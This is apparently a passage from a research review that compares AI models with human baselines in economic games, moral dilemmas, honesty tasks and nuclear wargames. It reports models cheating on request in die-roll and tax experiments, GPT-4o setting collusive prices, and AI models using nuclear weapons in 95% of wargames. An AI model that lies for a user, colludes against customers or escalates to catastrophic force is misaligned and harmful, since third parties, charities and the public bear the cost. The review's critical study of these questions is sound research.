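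Kimi K1.5 gave 25%, about the same as people. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave 17% and 16%, and the other three gave 2% or less. The evidence that these five models are less generous than people is weaker than the evidence that the other four are more generous, because the models had read advice to give the minimum and the people behind the human estimate generally had not. A model that gives half despite that advice would probably give at least as much without it, but one that gives nothing may only be following the advice.

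Higher stakes therefore don't refute the claim that some models are more generous than people, but they can change how a less generous model compares. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 34% in the dictator game at the lowest stakes, which is well below the 44% that unpaid crowdworkers gave but close to the 33% given by those playing for a dollar.

The evidence does not support the claim that AI models in general are more generous than people. Under the same instructions, models' average gifts in the dictator game ranged from zero to 49%, a wider range than any plausible correction to the human data could cover. For several models, repeating one sentence or changing who owned the money changed offers more than real stakes change people's choices.

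Even where a model is reliably more cooperative than people, other people may not benefit. Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o set prices for one of two competing sellers. When the prompt implicitly encouraged the sellers to collude, GPT-4o charged more than either of the retrained versions, close to the monopoly price. Cooperation in a laboratory game gives both players more money, but in this market the extra money would come from the customers.

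## Moral judgement, honesty and the claim that AI is more ethical

Giving money away is only one part of ethical behaviour. Researchers also compare people and AI models on moral advice, honesty and willingness to punish unfairness, and use "ethical" to mean very different things. Suppose a customer gets $20 too much in change. Someone can judge that the customer should return the money, predict that they would return it themselves, or actually receive the extra $20 and decide whether to return it, which is the only one of the three that can cost them money.

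A language model can judge and predict as easily as a person can. Its output counts as an action when it has consequences, such as when the model files a report that determines someone's pay, but the model normally gives up nothing by acting well.

### Money against another person's pain

FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, gave 20 people £20 each and let them spend it to protect a stranger from painful electric shocks. In each of 20 rounds, participants could spend £1 to stop the shock, spend less to weaken it, or spend nothing and allow the strongest shock. A random draw then multiplied their remaining money by up to ten, so they could leave with as much as £200. Participants met the stranger beforehand and felt a mild sample shock. After each decision they watched the stranger's hand on what looked like a live video, but the stranger was working with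 the researchers and the video showed shocks recorded earlier.

Another 26 people read a short description of the experiment and said what they would do. They said they would keep £1.53 on average, and only 7% would keep anything. The people who thought the money and the shocks were real kept £12.52 on average, and all of them kept something. The researchers asked 88 other people to forecast the difference, and 74% wrongly expected people to keep less when the shocks were real.

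A model that says it would keep £5 therefore looks more selfish than the people who read the description, but much less selfish than the people in the laboratory.

Part of the gap may come from the question rather than the stakes. The description asked readers whether they would spend their £20 to stop all the shocks or keep the money. If 2 of the 26 kept everything and the others kept nothing, the average kept would be £1.54 (2 × £20 ÷ 26), within a penny of the published figure. People in the laboratory could compromise in every round, for example by paying 40p for a weaker shock. They had also signed up for a study of economic decisions, while the readers imagined taking part in a psychology experiment.

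FeldmanHall and colleagues then tested three hypothetical versions, each more detailed than the last, and people kept more money each time. In the most realistic version, participants met the stranger, felt the sample shock and made all 20 decisions, but knew that the money and the later shocks were imaginary. They kept about as much as people in the real version. Only 15 people took part, so a true difference of £3 could easily have gone undetected.

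Comparisons with AI often use people's answers to short written dilemmas, which were the furthest from real conduct in this experiment. Researchers who can't offer real stakes might still get answers closer to real conduct by describing the situation in detail and letting people choose step by step.

### Shocks to mice and to people

In the best-known dilemma in moral psychology, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it towards one person. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, built a version with mice. Each of 192 students saw two cages connected to a shock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. After a 20-second countdown, the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. No mouse actually received a shock. Another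 83 students read a description and said whether they would press the button.

Among the readers, 66% would have pressed the button to shock one mouse and spare five, while 84% of the students in the laboratory did press it. A model that presses the button in 75% of runs would look more willing than people to harm one to spare five if the baseline is the readers, but less willing if it is the students.

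Whether this shift is an improvement depends on one's moral theory. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their overall consequences, would say people behaved better in the laboratory. A deontologist, who holds that deliberately causing harm can be wrong whatever the result, might say they behaved worse. The £20 experiment is easier to interpret because people protected a stranger less when doing so cost them money.

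The size of the shift is also uncertain. Bostyn and colleagues did not randomly assign students to the two versions, and the students in the laboratory were on average 55% sure that no shock would follow. However, most of them also felt very uncomfortable, and excluding the 12 who were completely certain did not change the main results.

Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, object to inferring a moral theory from the choices. People may press the button for reasons unrelated to total harm, and a change of setting can make them more willing to act without changing how they reason. A running countdown, for example, might encourage them to press. The same objection applies to calling a model utilitarian because it chooses to pull the lever.

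Real stakes can change people's judgements as well as their actions. In *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014) asked whether a person in a trolley-like game show should press a button. When they staged the show, people were more likely to say yes if that person was a player than if that person was in the audience. When the show was hypothetical, people were more likely to say yes if the person was in the audience. One explanation they offer is that a real situation arouses emotions that people don't anticipate when they read about it. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, a commentary on the mouse experiment, Colman, Gold and Pulford point out that they had already compared hypothetical and real trolley problems in several studies.

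Hypothetical answers might still predict which people will act, even if they misstate how many. In the mouse experiment, students who gave more utilitarian answers to other dilemmas had higher odds of pressing the button, by a factor of 2.14 among the readers and 1.35 in the laboratory. Only the first figure was statistically significant, and Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical answers do not predict real behaviour. But the two figures don't clearly differ, because the gap on a logarithmic scale is about 0.9 standard errors and the usual threshold for significance is about 2. Evans and Brandt (2019) published a commentary on a limitation of the study's analysis.

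Later experiments found that people's answers to hypothetical dilemmas predict their real choices to some extent. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (Bostyn and colleagues, 2025), 794 people decided whether two volunteers or one would receive a real, painful shock, and their hypothetical answers moderately predicted their decisions. Bostyn, in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, describes the connection as very modest. Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, replaced the people on the tracks with other participants' $1 bonuses. The 301 participants had answered hypothetical trolley problems four or five years earlier, and those answers predicted their choices about the bonuses. But the decision-maker's own bonus was not at risk, so nobody would lose money by doing the right thing.

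Such correlations do not make a hypothetical baseline accurate. If everyone kept £11 more when the money was real, the people who kept the most on paper would still keep the most in the laboratory, and the correlation would be perfect. But the hypothetical average, which researchers usually compare with a model, would be £11 too low.

### Inferring lies from die rolls

People lie less when someone can catch them, which makes lying hard to study. In the die-roll method, a participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and earns more for a higher one. Researchers can't tell whether a particular person who reports a six is lying, but if a large group reports many more sixes than chance would produce, they can infer that some people lied.

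Suppose that 600 people roll once each and 200 report a six. About 100 should have rolled one, so roughly 100 of the other 500 lied, or 20%. In general, if r is the share of people who report a six, the estimated share of liars among those who rolled something else is:

(r − 1/6) ÷ (5/6)

In the example, this is (1/3 − 1/6) ÷ (5/6) = 0.2. The calculation assumes that every liar reports a six, but some people tell smaller lies, such as reporting a two as a five. Researchers therefore also use the average report. Honest reports average 3.5 and the maximum is 6, so an average of 4.0 means that the group took (4.0 − 3.5) ÷ (6 − 3.5) = 20% of what it could have gained by lying.

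*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) states that die-roll results predict fare-dodging on public transport, misconduct at school and deceptive sales practices. The die-roll task therefore has better evidence of external validity than most laboratory measures of ethics.

In *The Truth About Lies*, Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig (2019) combined 565 experiments that used die rolls or one of three other tasks. Dishonesty varied with the size of the reward and the harm to others, and it was more common in laboratory studies than in field studies. About as many people lied about die rolls as about how many number puzzles they had solved, but those who lied about die rolls told bigger lies. There was also substantial evidence of publication bias. A single figure for human honesty would therefore be a poor baseline, and researchers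 should compare a model with people doing the same task.

### Larger temptations and lost wallets

Larger rewards do not reliably make people lie more. In *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (2019), Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond combined data from 90 experiments and found that people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Raising the payoffs as much as 500-fold made little difference. But in *Incentives and Cheating* (2017), Kajackaite and Gneezy asked people to think of a number, roll a die and report whether the two matched. Nobody could expose a lie, and in this version people did lie more as the reward grew. Fear of looking dishonest may therefore explain part of the restraint in other experiments.

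Raising the amount of money at stake can even make people more honest. For *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues had assistants hand in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at the front desks of banks, hotels and other institutions in 40 countries. The employees, who did not know they were part of an experiment, contacted the owner about 40% of the time when the wallet held no money and 51% of the time when it held about $13. In three countries, the researchers also tested wallets with about $94. The rate there was 46% with no money, 61% with about $13 and 72% with about $94.

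Members of the public who forecast the results expected the opposite. Cohn and colleagues suggest that employees cared about the owner and that keeping a larger sum feels more like theft. The experiment had no hypothetical version, so it does not measure hypothetical bias. It does show that researchers can't assume people become less ethical as the stakes rise, because higher stakes may strengthen both the temptation and the reasons to resist it.

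### Moral advice from AI models

Some of the best-known evidence that AI is more ethical than people comes from ratings of written moral advice. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked 299 US adults to compare moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4 without telling them which were which. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations better in almost every respect. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from The Ethicist, a column in *The New York Times*. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

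Those ratings measure how readers respond to a moral judgement, not how people or AI systems behave. They are useful for assessing whether people will find a chatbot's advice convincing. That use doesn't need a high-stakes baseline, because neither a chatbot nor a newspaper columnist bears the consequences of the advice. Nearly all the people who read about the electric shocks said they would give up £20 to protect a stranger. A panel of judges would probably have rated that answer highly, although it poorly predicted what people did in the laboratory.

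### People and models asked to cheat for someone else

Köbis and colleagues compared conduct directly by asking people and AI models to report die rolls on someone else's behalf. They first measured how honest people were when reporting rolls for themselves. Each participant saw ten rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point reported. The rolls added up to 35 and the highest possible report was 60, so lying could earn a participant at most 25 cents more. Unlike in the usual method, the researchers could compare each report with the true roll, and people tend to be more honest when this is possible.

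Other participants had to delegate the reports to a simple program. The table gives the approximate share who chose full honesty.

| How people reported the rolls | Fully honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the numbers themselves | 95% |
| They wrote a rule for each possible roll | 75% |
| They chose an example dataset to train the program | 50% |
| They set a dial between accuracy and profit | 15% |

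With the same 25 cents at stake, the human baseline for honesty could range from 15% to 95%. People cheated more when they could get a dishonest result without explicitly stating the lie. A model that is honest in 80% of runs could therefore appear less honest or far more honest than people, depending on how the people gave their answers.

In the next experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human or AI agent. Another 975 people acted as agents, each carrying out four sets of instructions. Only one of the four sets counted for payment, and the agent earned 5 cents for every report that matched what the writer had wanted, up to 50 cents. The ten die rolls included two sixes, so an agent who reported honestly when the writer wanted ten sixes would have earned 10 cents. Refusing to cheat therefore cost 40 cents if that set counted, or 10 cents on average.

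Across the die-roll experiment and a later one on tax, human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat as much as possible. The models carried out about 95% in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. In a follow-up on the die-roll task, Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of the requests, while GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98%. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also produced the highly rated moral writing, which suggests that a model's good moral advice is weak evidence that it will behave well.

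Köbis and colleagues swapped the instructions, giving human agents those written for machines and giving the models those written for people. The models still complied and many people still refused, so the wording of the requests does not explain the difference.

In the tax experiment, people earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then had to declare their earnings. The Red Cross received 35% of whatever they declared, so hiding income took money from a charity. Choices in this task have predicted how people behave with real taxes. The models complied less often than in the die-roll task, but full compliance was still their most common response.

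Explicit prohibitions made the models more honest. The most effective was a sentence at the end of the user's message forbidding the model to misreport die rolls under any circumstances. General reminders about fairness worked well on GPT-4, but the three newer models still usually cheated in the die-roll task. How often a company's system would cheat therefore depends partly on the instructions the company adds. The tests used models from 2023 and 2024, so current models may behave differently.

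Higher stakes could also change how people behave. An employee who refuses a manager's order may lose a job rather than 40 cents, so more people might comply. If human compliance rose to 60%, the gap in the tax experiment would disappear, while the one in the die-roll experiment would shrink to about 35 percentage points. But compliance could also fall, because helping an employer evade tax can bring a fine or a prison sentence and does more harm than these participants could. The experiment is good evidence that those models were more obedient than people when refusing put only 40 cents at risk, but it doesn't establish how large the difference would be in an office.

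### Punishing unfairness for a fraction of a cent

Someone who pays to punish unfair treatment of others gives up money for a principle. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults with four models in a game that offered this choice. In each of 60 rounds, one player divided 30 points with another. The participant, who had 10 points, could accept the division or pay between 0 and 9 points to reduce the first player's earnings to zero. Each model played the game 1,017 times, each time with the age, gender and personality scores of one of the adults.

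All four models punished more often than people. For o3-mini, the odds of punishing were 11.7 times the human odds. If people punished in half of the rounds, for example, o3-mini would punish in about 92% of them. People punished more as the division became less equal, and less as punishment became more expensive. The models responded less to the price, and their punishment jumped as soon as the division moved from 15:15 to 16:14. GPT-3.5 punished more when punishment was more expensive.

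One point was worth 0.01 yuan to the human players, so even the most expensive punishment cost them only 0.09 yuan, or a little over one US cent. The models paid nothing and only stated what they would do, and the researchers simulated the players who were supposed to suffer.

Larger stakes would probably make people punish less, as they did in the Indian ultimatum experiment. If the models' answers stayed the same, the gap would widen.

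Part of the gap may also come from requiring participants to rate their emotions before deciding, which Liu and colleagues found made people punish more. The ratings increased punishment by GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 even more than by people, so the differences between those models and people would probably be smaller without them.

The results support the claim that these models were stricter than people, but not that they were more ethical. Frequent punishment isn't obviously better. Taking everything from someone who kept 16 points out of 30 puts equality ahead of almost everything else, and many people would call it disproportionate.

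### Condemnation and transfers of a few cents

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) compares what models say about a person with how they treat that person. Vitali and Banaji gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a story in which a man and a woman have both performed surgery, and Person X says the man is more likely to be a doctor. The models rated this statement for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justice on scales from 1 to 7. The human data came from earlier experiments by Cao and colleagues (2019).

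The models judged more harshly than people, with median ratings of 2 for GPT-4o and 1 for Claude, compared with 3 or 4 for humans. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, because the models had themselves just used similar statistical reasoning to estimate whether a man or a woman was the pilot of an aircraft.

But the models' own beliefs give them a reason to reject Person X's statement. Let p be the chance that someone is a doctor before we know about the surgery, d the share of doctors who perform surgery and n the share of nurses who do. Once we know that the person has performed surgery, the chance that they are a doctor is:

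p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × n)

In a related task, the models almost always set n to zero. The formula then gives 100% for any value of p above zero, so the man and the woman are both certainly doctors and Person X is wrong. People tended to believe that some nurses perform surgery, which means the man and the woman could have different probabilities of being doctors. The charge of hypocrisy therefore fits the people better than the models, at least on accuracy.

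In another test, participants could send money to Person X, who had said either that the man was more likely to be a doctor or that both were equally likely. People had up to $0.30 of real money to send, and they sent less in the first case. The models received no money and only named a sum. Claude chose $0 in the first case and $0.15 in the second, while GPT-4o chose $0.14 and $0.15.

GPT-4o's condemnation therefore had almost no effect on its transfers, while Claude's condemnation cost Person X the whole amount. The ratings alone would have made the two models look much more alike. The transfers are still weak evidence about conduct, because thirty cents is a small sum even for the people, and an imaginary transfer is closer to a prediction than to an act. Nobody has tested whether people with $300 to give would treat both versions of Person X equally. If they did, Claude would look far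 more punitive than people.

### Which comparisons measure conduct

The table separates what each side did from what it only said.

| Comparison | People | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advice (Dillion and colleagues) | Wrote an opinion | Wrote an opinion | Readers slightly preferred GPT-4o |
| Cheating on request (Köbis and colleagues) | Reported numbers, and lost up to 40 cents by refusing | Reported numbers, with nothing to lose | Models cheated more |
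| Punishing unfairness (Liu and colleagues) | Paid up to about one cent | Said they would pay | Models punished more |
| Rating Person X (Vitali and Banaji) | Gave a rating | Gave a rating | Models were harsher |
| Sending money to Person X (Vitali and Banaji) | Divided up to 30 real cents | Named a sum | Claude penalised Person X heavily, GPT-4o hardly at all |

Only the cheating experiment compares the conduct of people and models, and in it the people behaved more ethically. The claim that AI is more ethical than people rests mainly on ratings of advice rather than conduct. Those ratings support the narrower claim that readers often prefer a model's moral opinions to a person's.

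Raising the stakes for human participants would not be enough to make the comparison fair, because higher stakes can make people behave less or more ethically. People protected a stranger less when the money seemed real, but they were more likely to return a wallet when it held more cash. A claim about how ethical a model is compared with people therefore needs human data on the same kind of act, with similar consequences for whoever might be harmed.

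## How people play nuclear wargames

Experimenters cannot give people real consequences for launching a nuclear weapon, so most human data on nuclear decisions come from wargames. These are structured simulations of a conflict in which players choose actions for a state or a military force. *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) presents wargames as a way to study events too rare to observe directly.

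Researchers can't check a wargame against a nuclear war between states the way economists check hypothetical gambles against paid ones. Only one country has used nuclear weapons in war, and no other country had any at the time. Popular Science's *How a video game could help us better understand nuclear war* describes the real-world data as a sample of one. The shift in human behaviour between the game and the world, H_L − H_R, is therefore unknown for nuclear decisions, and its direction is uncertain. *Experimental Wargaming at Sandia National Laboratories* (Reinhardt, Lakkaraju and Armenta, 2023) lists how to validate wargames among the field's open questions.

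### Two games at RAND

The closest thing to a test of realism comes from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. In the mid-1950s, two of its divisions each built a Cold War game. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) compares the two games using RAND's archives.

RAND's mathematicians wanted fixed rules so they could test strategies scientifically. Their players ran simplified economies, and a table gave the damage from a hydrogen bomb as percentages of the target's capital, population and forces. The players used nuclear weapons repeatedly. In one game, the United States and the Soviet Union bombed each other in their early moves, and a player representing the Middle East then occupied both. The final game ended when atomic war broke out after about two simulated years.

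The social scientists considered this unrealistic, so they built a political game. Teams acted as governments, and a "Committee on Nature" introduced events that no government controlled, such as famines and the deaths of important people. They played four times between February 1955 and April 1956, and nobody used a nuclear weapon. W. P. Davison of RAND wrote that players felt a "crushing responsibility". People who had called for bold policies in print or in the classroom usually became cautious when they had to make the decisions.

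Emery argues that the political game's realism engaged the players' emotions and moral intuitions, which restrained them. But the two games differed in many other ways.

| | Mathematicians' game | Social scientists' game |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Included only one political scientist | Regional specialists, joined by State Department officials in the last game |
| Role | Players jointly ran 19 countries | Each team acted for one government or for Western Europe |
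| Moves | A limited set with calculated effects | Anything the referees judged feasible |
| Information | Players could see one another's boards | Moves went secretly through the referees |
| Length | Two weeks | From a few days to about four weeks |
| Nuclear use | Several times | Never |

Some of these differences could have prevented nuclear use even if realism had no effect. Most teams in the political game had to do what they thought their real governments would do, and no government had used a nuclear weapon since 1945. Only the US team could choose whatever strategy it thought best. In one example, the Soviet team followed a "peaceful" foreign policy, which gave the others little reason to consider a nuclear strike. The designers also partly credited the players for taking their roles so seriously.

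The players' reasons are hard to recover. The mathematicians recorded their game, but RAND had no machine that could play the recordings. The surviving records of both games contain no explicit moral arguments, so Emery infers the role of moral intuition from what the players did and how they later described the experience.

Four games is also a small sample. If half of all such games went nuclear, there would still be about a 6% chance (0.5⁴) that none of these four did. The comparison supports the view that people can behave very differently in two games about the same conflict, but it doesn't establish that realism caused the difference or that real leaders would be even more cautious.

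### US officials in Cold War games

The political game spread from RAND to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the US government. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied the declassified records of 26 games from 1958 to 1972. The players included senior diplomats, military officers and civilian strategists. One was McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson.

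Players used nuclear weapons in two of the 26 games, or 8%. According to Emery, they did so when US troops faced a serious defeat, and they regretted it afterwards. If the 26 games were a random sample of such exercises, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would be about 1% to 25%.

Pauly also looked for the reasons players gave for holding back. The table uses the counts from Ludvik's (2019) review of Pauly's study in *Article Review 120*. Players could give several reasons in the same game.

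| Reason | Concern | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | The enemy might retaliate | 12 |
| Practicality | Nuclear weapons were unnecessary or would not work well | 9 |
| Reputation | Allies, the public or colleagues would disapprove | 8 |
| Ethics | Using nuclear weapons would be wrong | 3 |
| Precedent | Using them would weaken the tradition of non-use | 1 |

An AI model that discusses retaliation at length and never mentions morality would therefore sound much like these officials. The officials may still have had moral objections. Emery suggests that strategists treated ethics as a private matter and argued in the terms their profession accepted.

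Ludvik finds about a quarter of Pauly's coding decisions debatable. In one game, players saw no real role for nuclear weapons in a limited conflict and also worried about escalation, but Pauly counted only deterrence. The published descriptions of some scenarios are only a few words long, such as "Poland crisis", which is a more serious problem for a human baseline. If that game resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, in which NATO did not fight, the lack of a nuclear strike is weak evidence of restraint. Other scenarios were harder tests. The designers of the game DETEX tried to make small nuclear weapons attractive and low-risk, yet the US players never saw how nuclear bombing could effectively deter further attacks.

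Players often took the games seriously. Among 77 participants in games at MIT, 65% reported "extreme" or "intense" emotional involvement. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Pentagon official John McNaughton said the crisis "sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are", referring to games designed by the economist Thomas Schelling. But his remark is about how the crisis felt, and players who find a game realistic may still act differently when people could die. Ludvik points out that players know a wargame has no real consequences.

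### An online game and a survey

Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, collected far more data with an online game called SIGNAL. Three players each run a fictional country for up to five rounds, and two of the countries have nuclear weapons. Players earn points for infrastructure, resources and keeping their own territory, and the highest score wins. The players included crowdworkers and people from a laboratory pool at the University of California, Berkeley.

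Reddie and Goldblum wanted to know whether smaller, more specialised nuclear weapons make nuclear war more likely. In 209 games, the nuclear powers had only high-yield weapons. In another 216, they also had "tailored" ones, which either destroyed a smaller area or temporarily disabled infrastructure.

The results are coefficients from a logistic regression, a model of the chance that something happens. A constant b in this model corresponds to a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b)). For games with only high-yield weapons, the constant is 0.981, so the probability of nuclear use is:

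1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.981)) = 0.73

Players therefore used nuclear weapons in about 73% of these games, and the rate was almost the same with tailored weapons.

Reddie and Goldblum also tested the effect of tailored nuclear weapons in a survey that imitated situations from the game. In the two relevant versions, 208 people advised a leader who faced an adversary's plan for a nearby military base, then a cyber attack from an unknown source, and finally a nuclear threat. They could recommend as many responses as they liked. About 33% recommended using nuclear weapons when only high-yield ones were available, and 64% did so when tailored ones were also available. Tailored weapons nearly doubled support for nuclear use in the survey but had no clear effect in the game.

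The game's 73% is the share of games in which either of the two armed players launched, while the survey's 33% is the share of respondents who recommended nuclear use with the same weapons. One player must go first in each nuclear game, so about 36% of the armed players started a nuclear exchange, which is close to the survey's figure. The 73% is a suitable baseline for two AI models playing against each other, but it would be misleading for a single model's decision to strike first.

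The survey figures also depend on what counts as support. About 9% of respondents given high-yield weapons, and 15% of those also given tailored ones, ranked nuclear use as their top recommendation. An AI model that must choose one action should be compared with these figures rather than with the 33% and 64%.

Reddie argued in the World Economic Forum's *Researchers want you to play this game to understand the risks* (2019) that survey respondents have "no skin in the game", whereas players with something to win are more likely to respond as they would in real life. A score gives players a reason to think about their moves, but a player who launches a nuclear weapon risks only losing the game, and may launch because it helps them win.

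The rules of SIGNAL made nuclear weapons useful for winning. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) reports that a nuclear strike cost about as much as other military actions. A high-yield strike always destroyed its main target, while a conventional attack could fail, and only nuclear weapons destroyed territory permanently. The game had no special penalty for using them, because the designers did not want to discourage the behaviour they were studying. This design is reasonable for comparing two arsenals under the same rules, but the overall rate of nuclear use could have been very different if strikes had cost more or less.

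Players also knew which round was the last, so they could attack in it without fear of retaliation. Excluding the final round lowers nuclear use from 73% to 61% of games with only high-yield weapons, and to 66% of games with tailored ones. Letchford and colleagues also saw some players use nuclear weapons at random or behave irrationally to provoke others.

### Teams in a three-hour crisis

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, found much less nuclear use in a slower game they designed to study cyber attacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons. The 580 players formed 115 teams, usually of four to six people, and each team acted as a national cabinet. More than half of the players were professionals with at least 15 years' experience, but only 16% described themselves as nuclear experts. They played online and at universities, military colleges and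 other institutions in several countries.

Teams planned their responses to two crises. In the first, a nuclear-armed neighbour seized a disputed region. In the second, the neighbour invaded the team's country, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first. No team chose a nuclear attack in the first crisis, and 9% did in the second. Players who held back said they wanted to avoid nuclear war or catastrophic loss of life.

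Some teams had a cyber weapon that was likely to stop the enemy from launching, and others learned that the enemy had such a weapon against them. In the second crisis, nuclear use varied with who had the weapon:

| Who had the cyber weapon | Teams that used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Only the team | 21% |
| Both sides | 11% |
| Only the enemy | 0% |
| Neither side | 0% |

One page of information could therefore raise the human baseline from zero to about one in five. Players also held back for more than one reason. Some whose control systems were vulnerable did so because they doubted their own nuclear weapons would work.

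The rate of nuclear use leaves out other dangerous choices. In the second crisis, 81% of teams put their nuclear forces on alert. To keep a cyber attack from disarming them, some teams let lower-ranking commanders launch or made retaliation automatic. One team ordered commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if the enemy attacked only the control system. An AI model that used nuclear weapons slightly more often than these teams, but never delegated or automated a launch, would not clearly be more dangerous.

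The teams only wrote plans, with no one playing the enemy. They did not have to react to a counterattack or watch a conflict escalate over several rounds, as players do in SIGNAL. Their 9% is a baseline for a first response to a severe crisis and may understate how often a longer game would lead to nuclear use.

### Pressure to act and pressure to hold back

Wargames can encourage players to use nuclear weapons. Designers often choose a crisis because it raises the question of nuclear use, and players may find doing nothing dull. Nobody dies, and the game ends before players have to govern a ruined country. *Politically unthinkable* (2024) examines why nuclear use occurs in scenarios but not in practice, and argues that scenarios should include the political factors seen in real crises and wars.

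According to the Institute for Defense Analyses, US intelligence found that every military exercise it observed by the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, between 1961 and 1970 escalated to simulated nuclear use. But armed forces hold such exercises partly to train for nuclear war and to deter the other side, so this finding is not evidence that commanders would have chosen nuclear war if they could have avoided it.

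Other features of wargames encourage caution. An official who launches a nuclear strike in front of colleagues may look reckless and has to work with them the next day. Pauly found that players worried about their reputation among their peers, whereas SIGNAL's online players were relatively anonymous. Reddie and Goldblum note that some traditional wargames end as soon as someone uses a nuclear weapon, which gives players who want to keep playing a reason to hold back.

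Nobody has measured how strong these opposing pressures are. A low rate among officials could be too low because they were protecting their reputations, or too high because no lives were at risk. Real leaders would feel both pressures more strongly, along with fear and exhaustion that a game lasting a few hours can hardly reproduce.

### Officials and everyone else

Researchers disagree about whether we can learn anything about nuclear decisions from players who are not officials. *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons*, the Belfer Center's announcement of a talk by Pauly, gives the main argument for studying officials, which is that the public does not decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The historical games support distinguishing officials from other players. Ludvik reports that Pauly's officials were much more cautious than non-elite players, such as the undergraduates who played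 similar games at Stanford University in the 1960s.

The main evidence on the other side is the political scientist Joshua Kertzer's 2022 meta-analysis of experiments on both political elites and ordinary citizens. Guntermann and Lenz (2022) report in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* that the effect of an experimental change differed significantly between the two groups in only 19 of 162 comparisons (12%), and they found that this result survived many robustness tests. They also report that the groups had similar attitudes to foreign policy after Kertzer accounted for demographic differences.

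Officials and the public can react similarly to a new threat even if one group is more aggressive overall. Suppose the threat raises support for a nuclear strike from 10% to 20% among officials and from 40% to 50% among the public. The effect is ten points in both groups, but support is 30 points higher among the public. Kertzer's finding of similar effects therefore gives little reason to use the public as a baseline in place of officials.

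Adjusting for demographics can also remove differences between officials and the public that a baseline should reflect. Peez summarises recent research as finding that gaps between elites and the public come largely from differences such as age, education and income. But if officials are more cautious because they are older, a sample of young crowdworkers will still overstate how readily officials would launch nuclear weapons. Researchers could reduce this error by recruiting people who resemble officials in these respects.

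SIGNAL provides some evidence that expertise makes little difference within a single game. Working in national security had no clear effect on whether a player used nuclear weapons first. Players who reported knowledge of nuclear issues had about 26% lower odds of doing so, but this result was borderline significant. Women had about 28% lower odds than men, so the mix of men and women among the players can also change the baseline.

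Surveys of the public have a further weakness, because support for a nuclear strike depends on the alternatives in the question. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports experiments with 2,957 paid participants in the United States, who chose between continuing a ground war against Iran and ending it with a nuclear strike on a city. Support for the strike grew as more American soldiers were expected to die in the ground war. A strike that would kill thousands of civilians could also become acceptable as a "lesser evil" when another option would kill millions. Researchers who use such a survey as a baseline should therefore give the AI model the same options and casualty estimates.

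### A fair range for the human baseline

| Setting | What the rate counts | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| RAND political game (Emery) | Games | 0% |
| Cold War games with officials (Pauly) | Games | 8% |
| First cyber-nuclear crisis (Schneider and colleagues) | Teams | 0% |
| Second cyber-nuclear crisis (Schneider and colleagues) | Teams | 9%, or 0% to 21% depending on the version |
| SIGNAL survey (Reddie and Goldblum) | People whose top recommendation was nuclear use | 9% to 15% |
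| SIGNAL survey (Reddie and Goldblum) | People who recommended nuclear use at all | 33% to 64% |
| SIGNAL game (Reddie and Goldblum) | Armed players who used nuclear weapons first | 36% |
| SIGNAL game (Reddie and Goldblum) | Games | 73%, or 61% to 66% without the last round |

Human rates of nuclear use range from zero to about 73%, but a comparison with AI should cite only the rates from games like its own. If models act as leaders or advisers in a detailed crisis, the best baseline is experienced people discussing a similar crisis, who used nuclear weapons in roughly 0% to 10% of cases and about 20% in one version. If models compete for points and nuclear weapons carry no special penalty, the SIGNAL rate of 60% to 75% of games is more suitable. The 95% that Payne recorded for AI models is more than 80 points above the 0% to 10% range and 20 to 35 points above the SIGNAL rate.

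Study design clearly explains part of the range in human results. With the same type of player, the cyber weapon changed nuclear use by up to 21 points, and the final round of SIGNAL accounted for about 7 to 12 points. Counting only top recommendations lowered the survey rates by 24 to 49 points.

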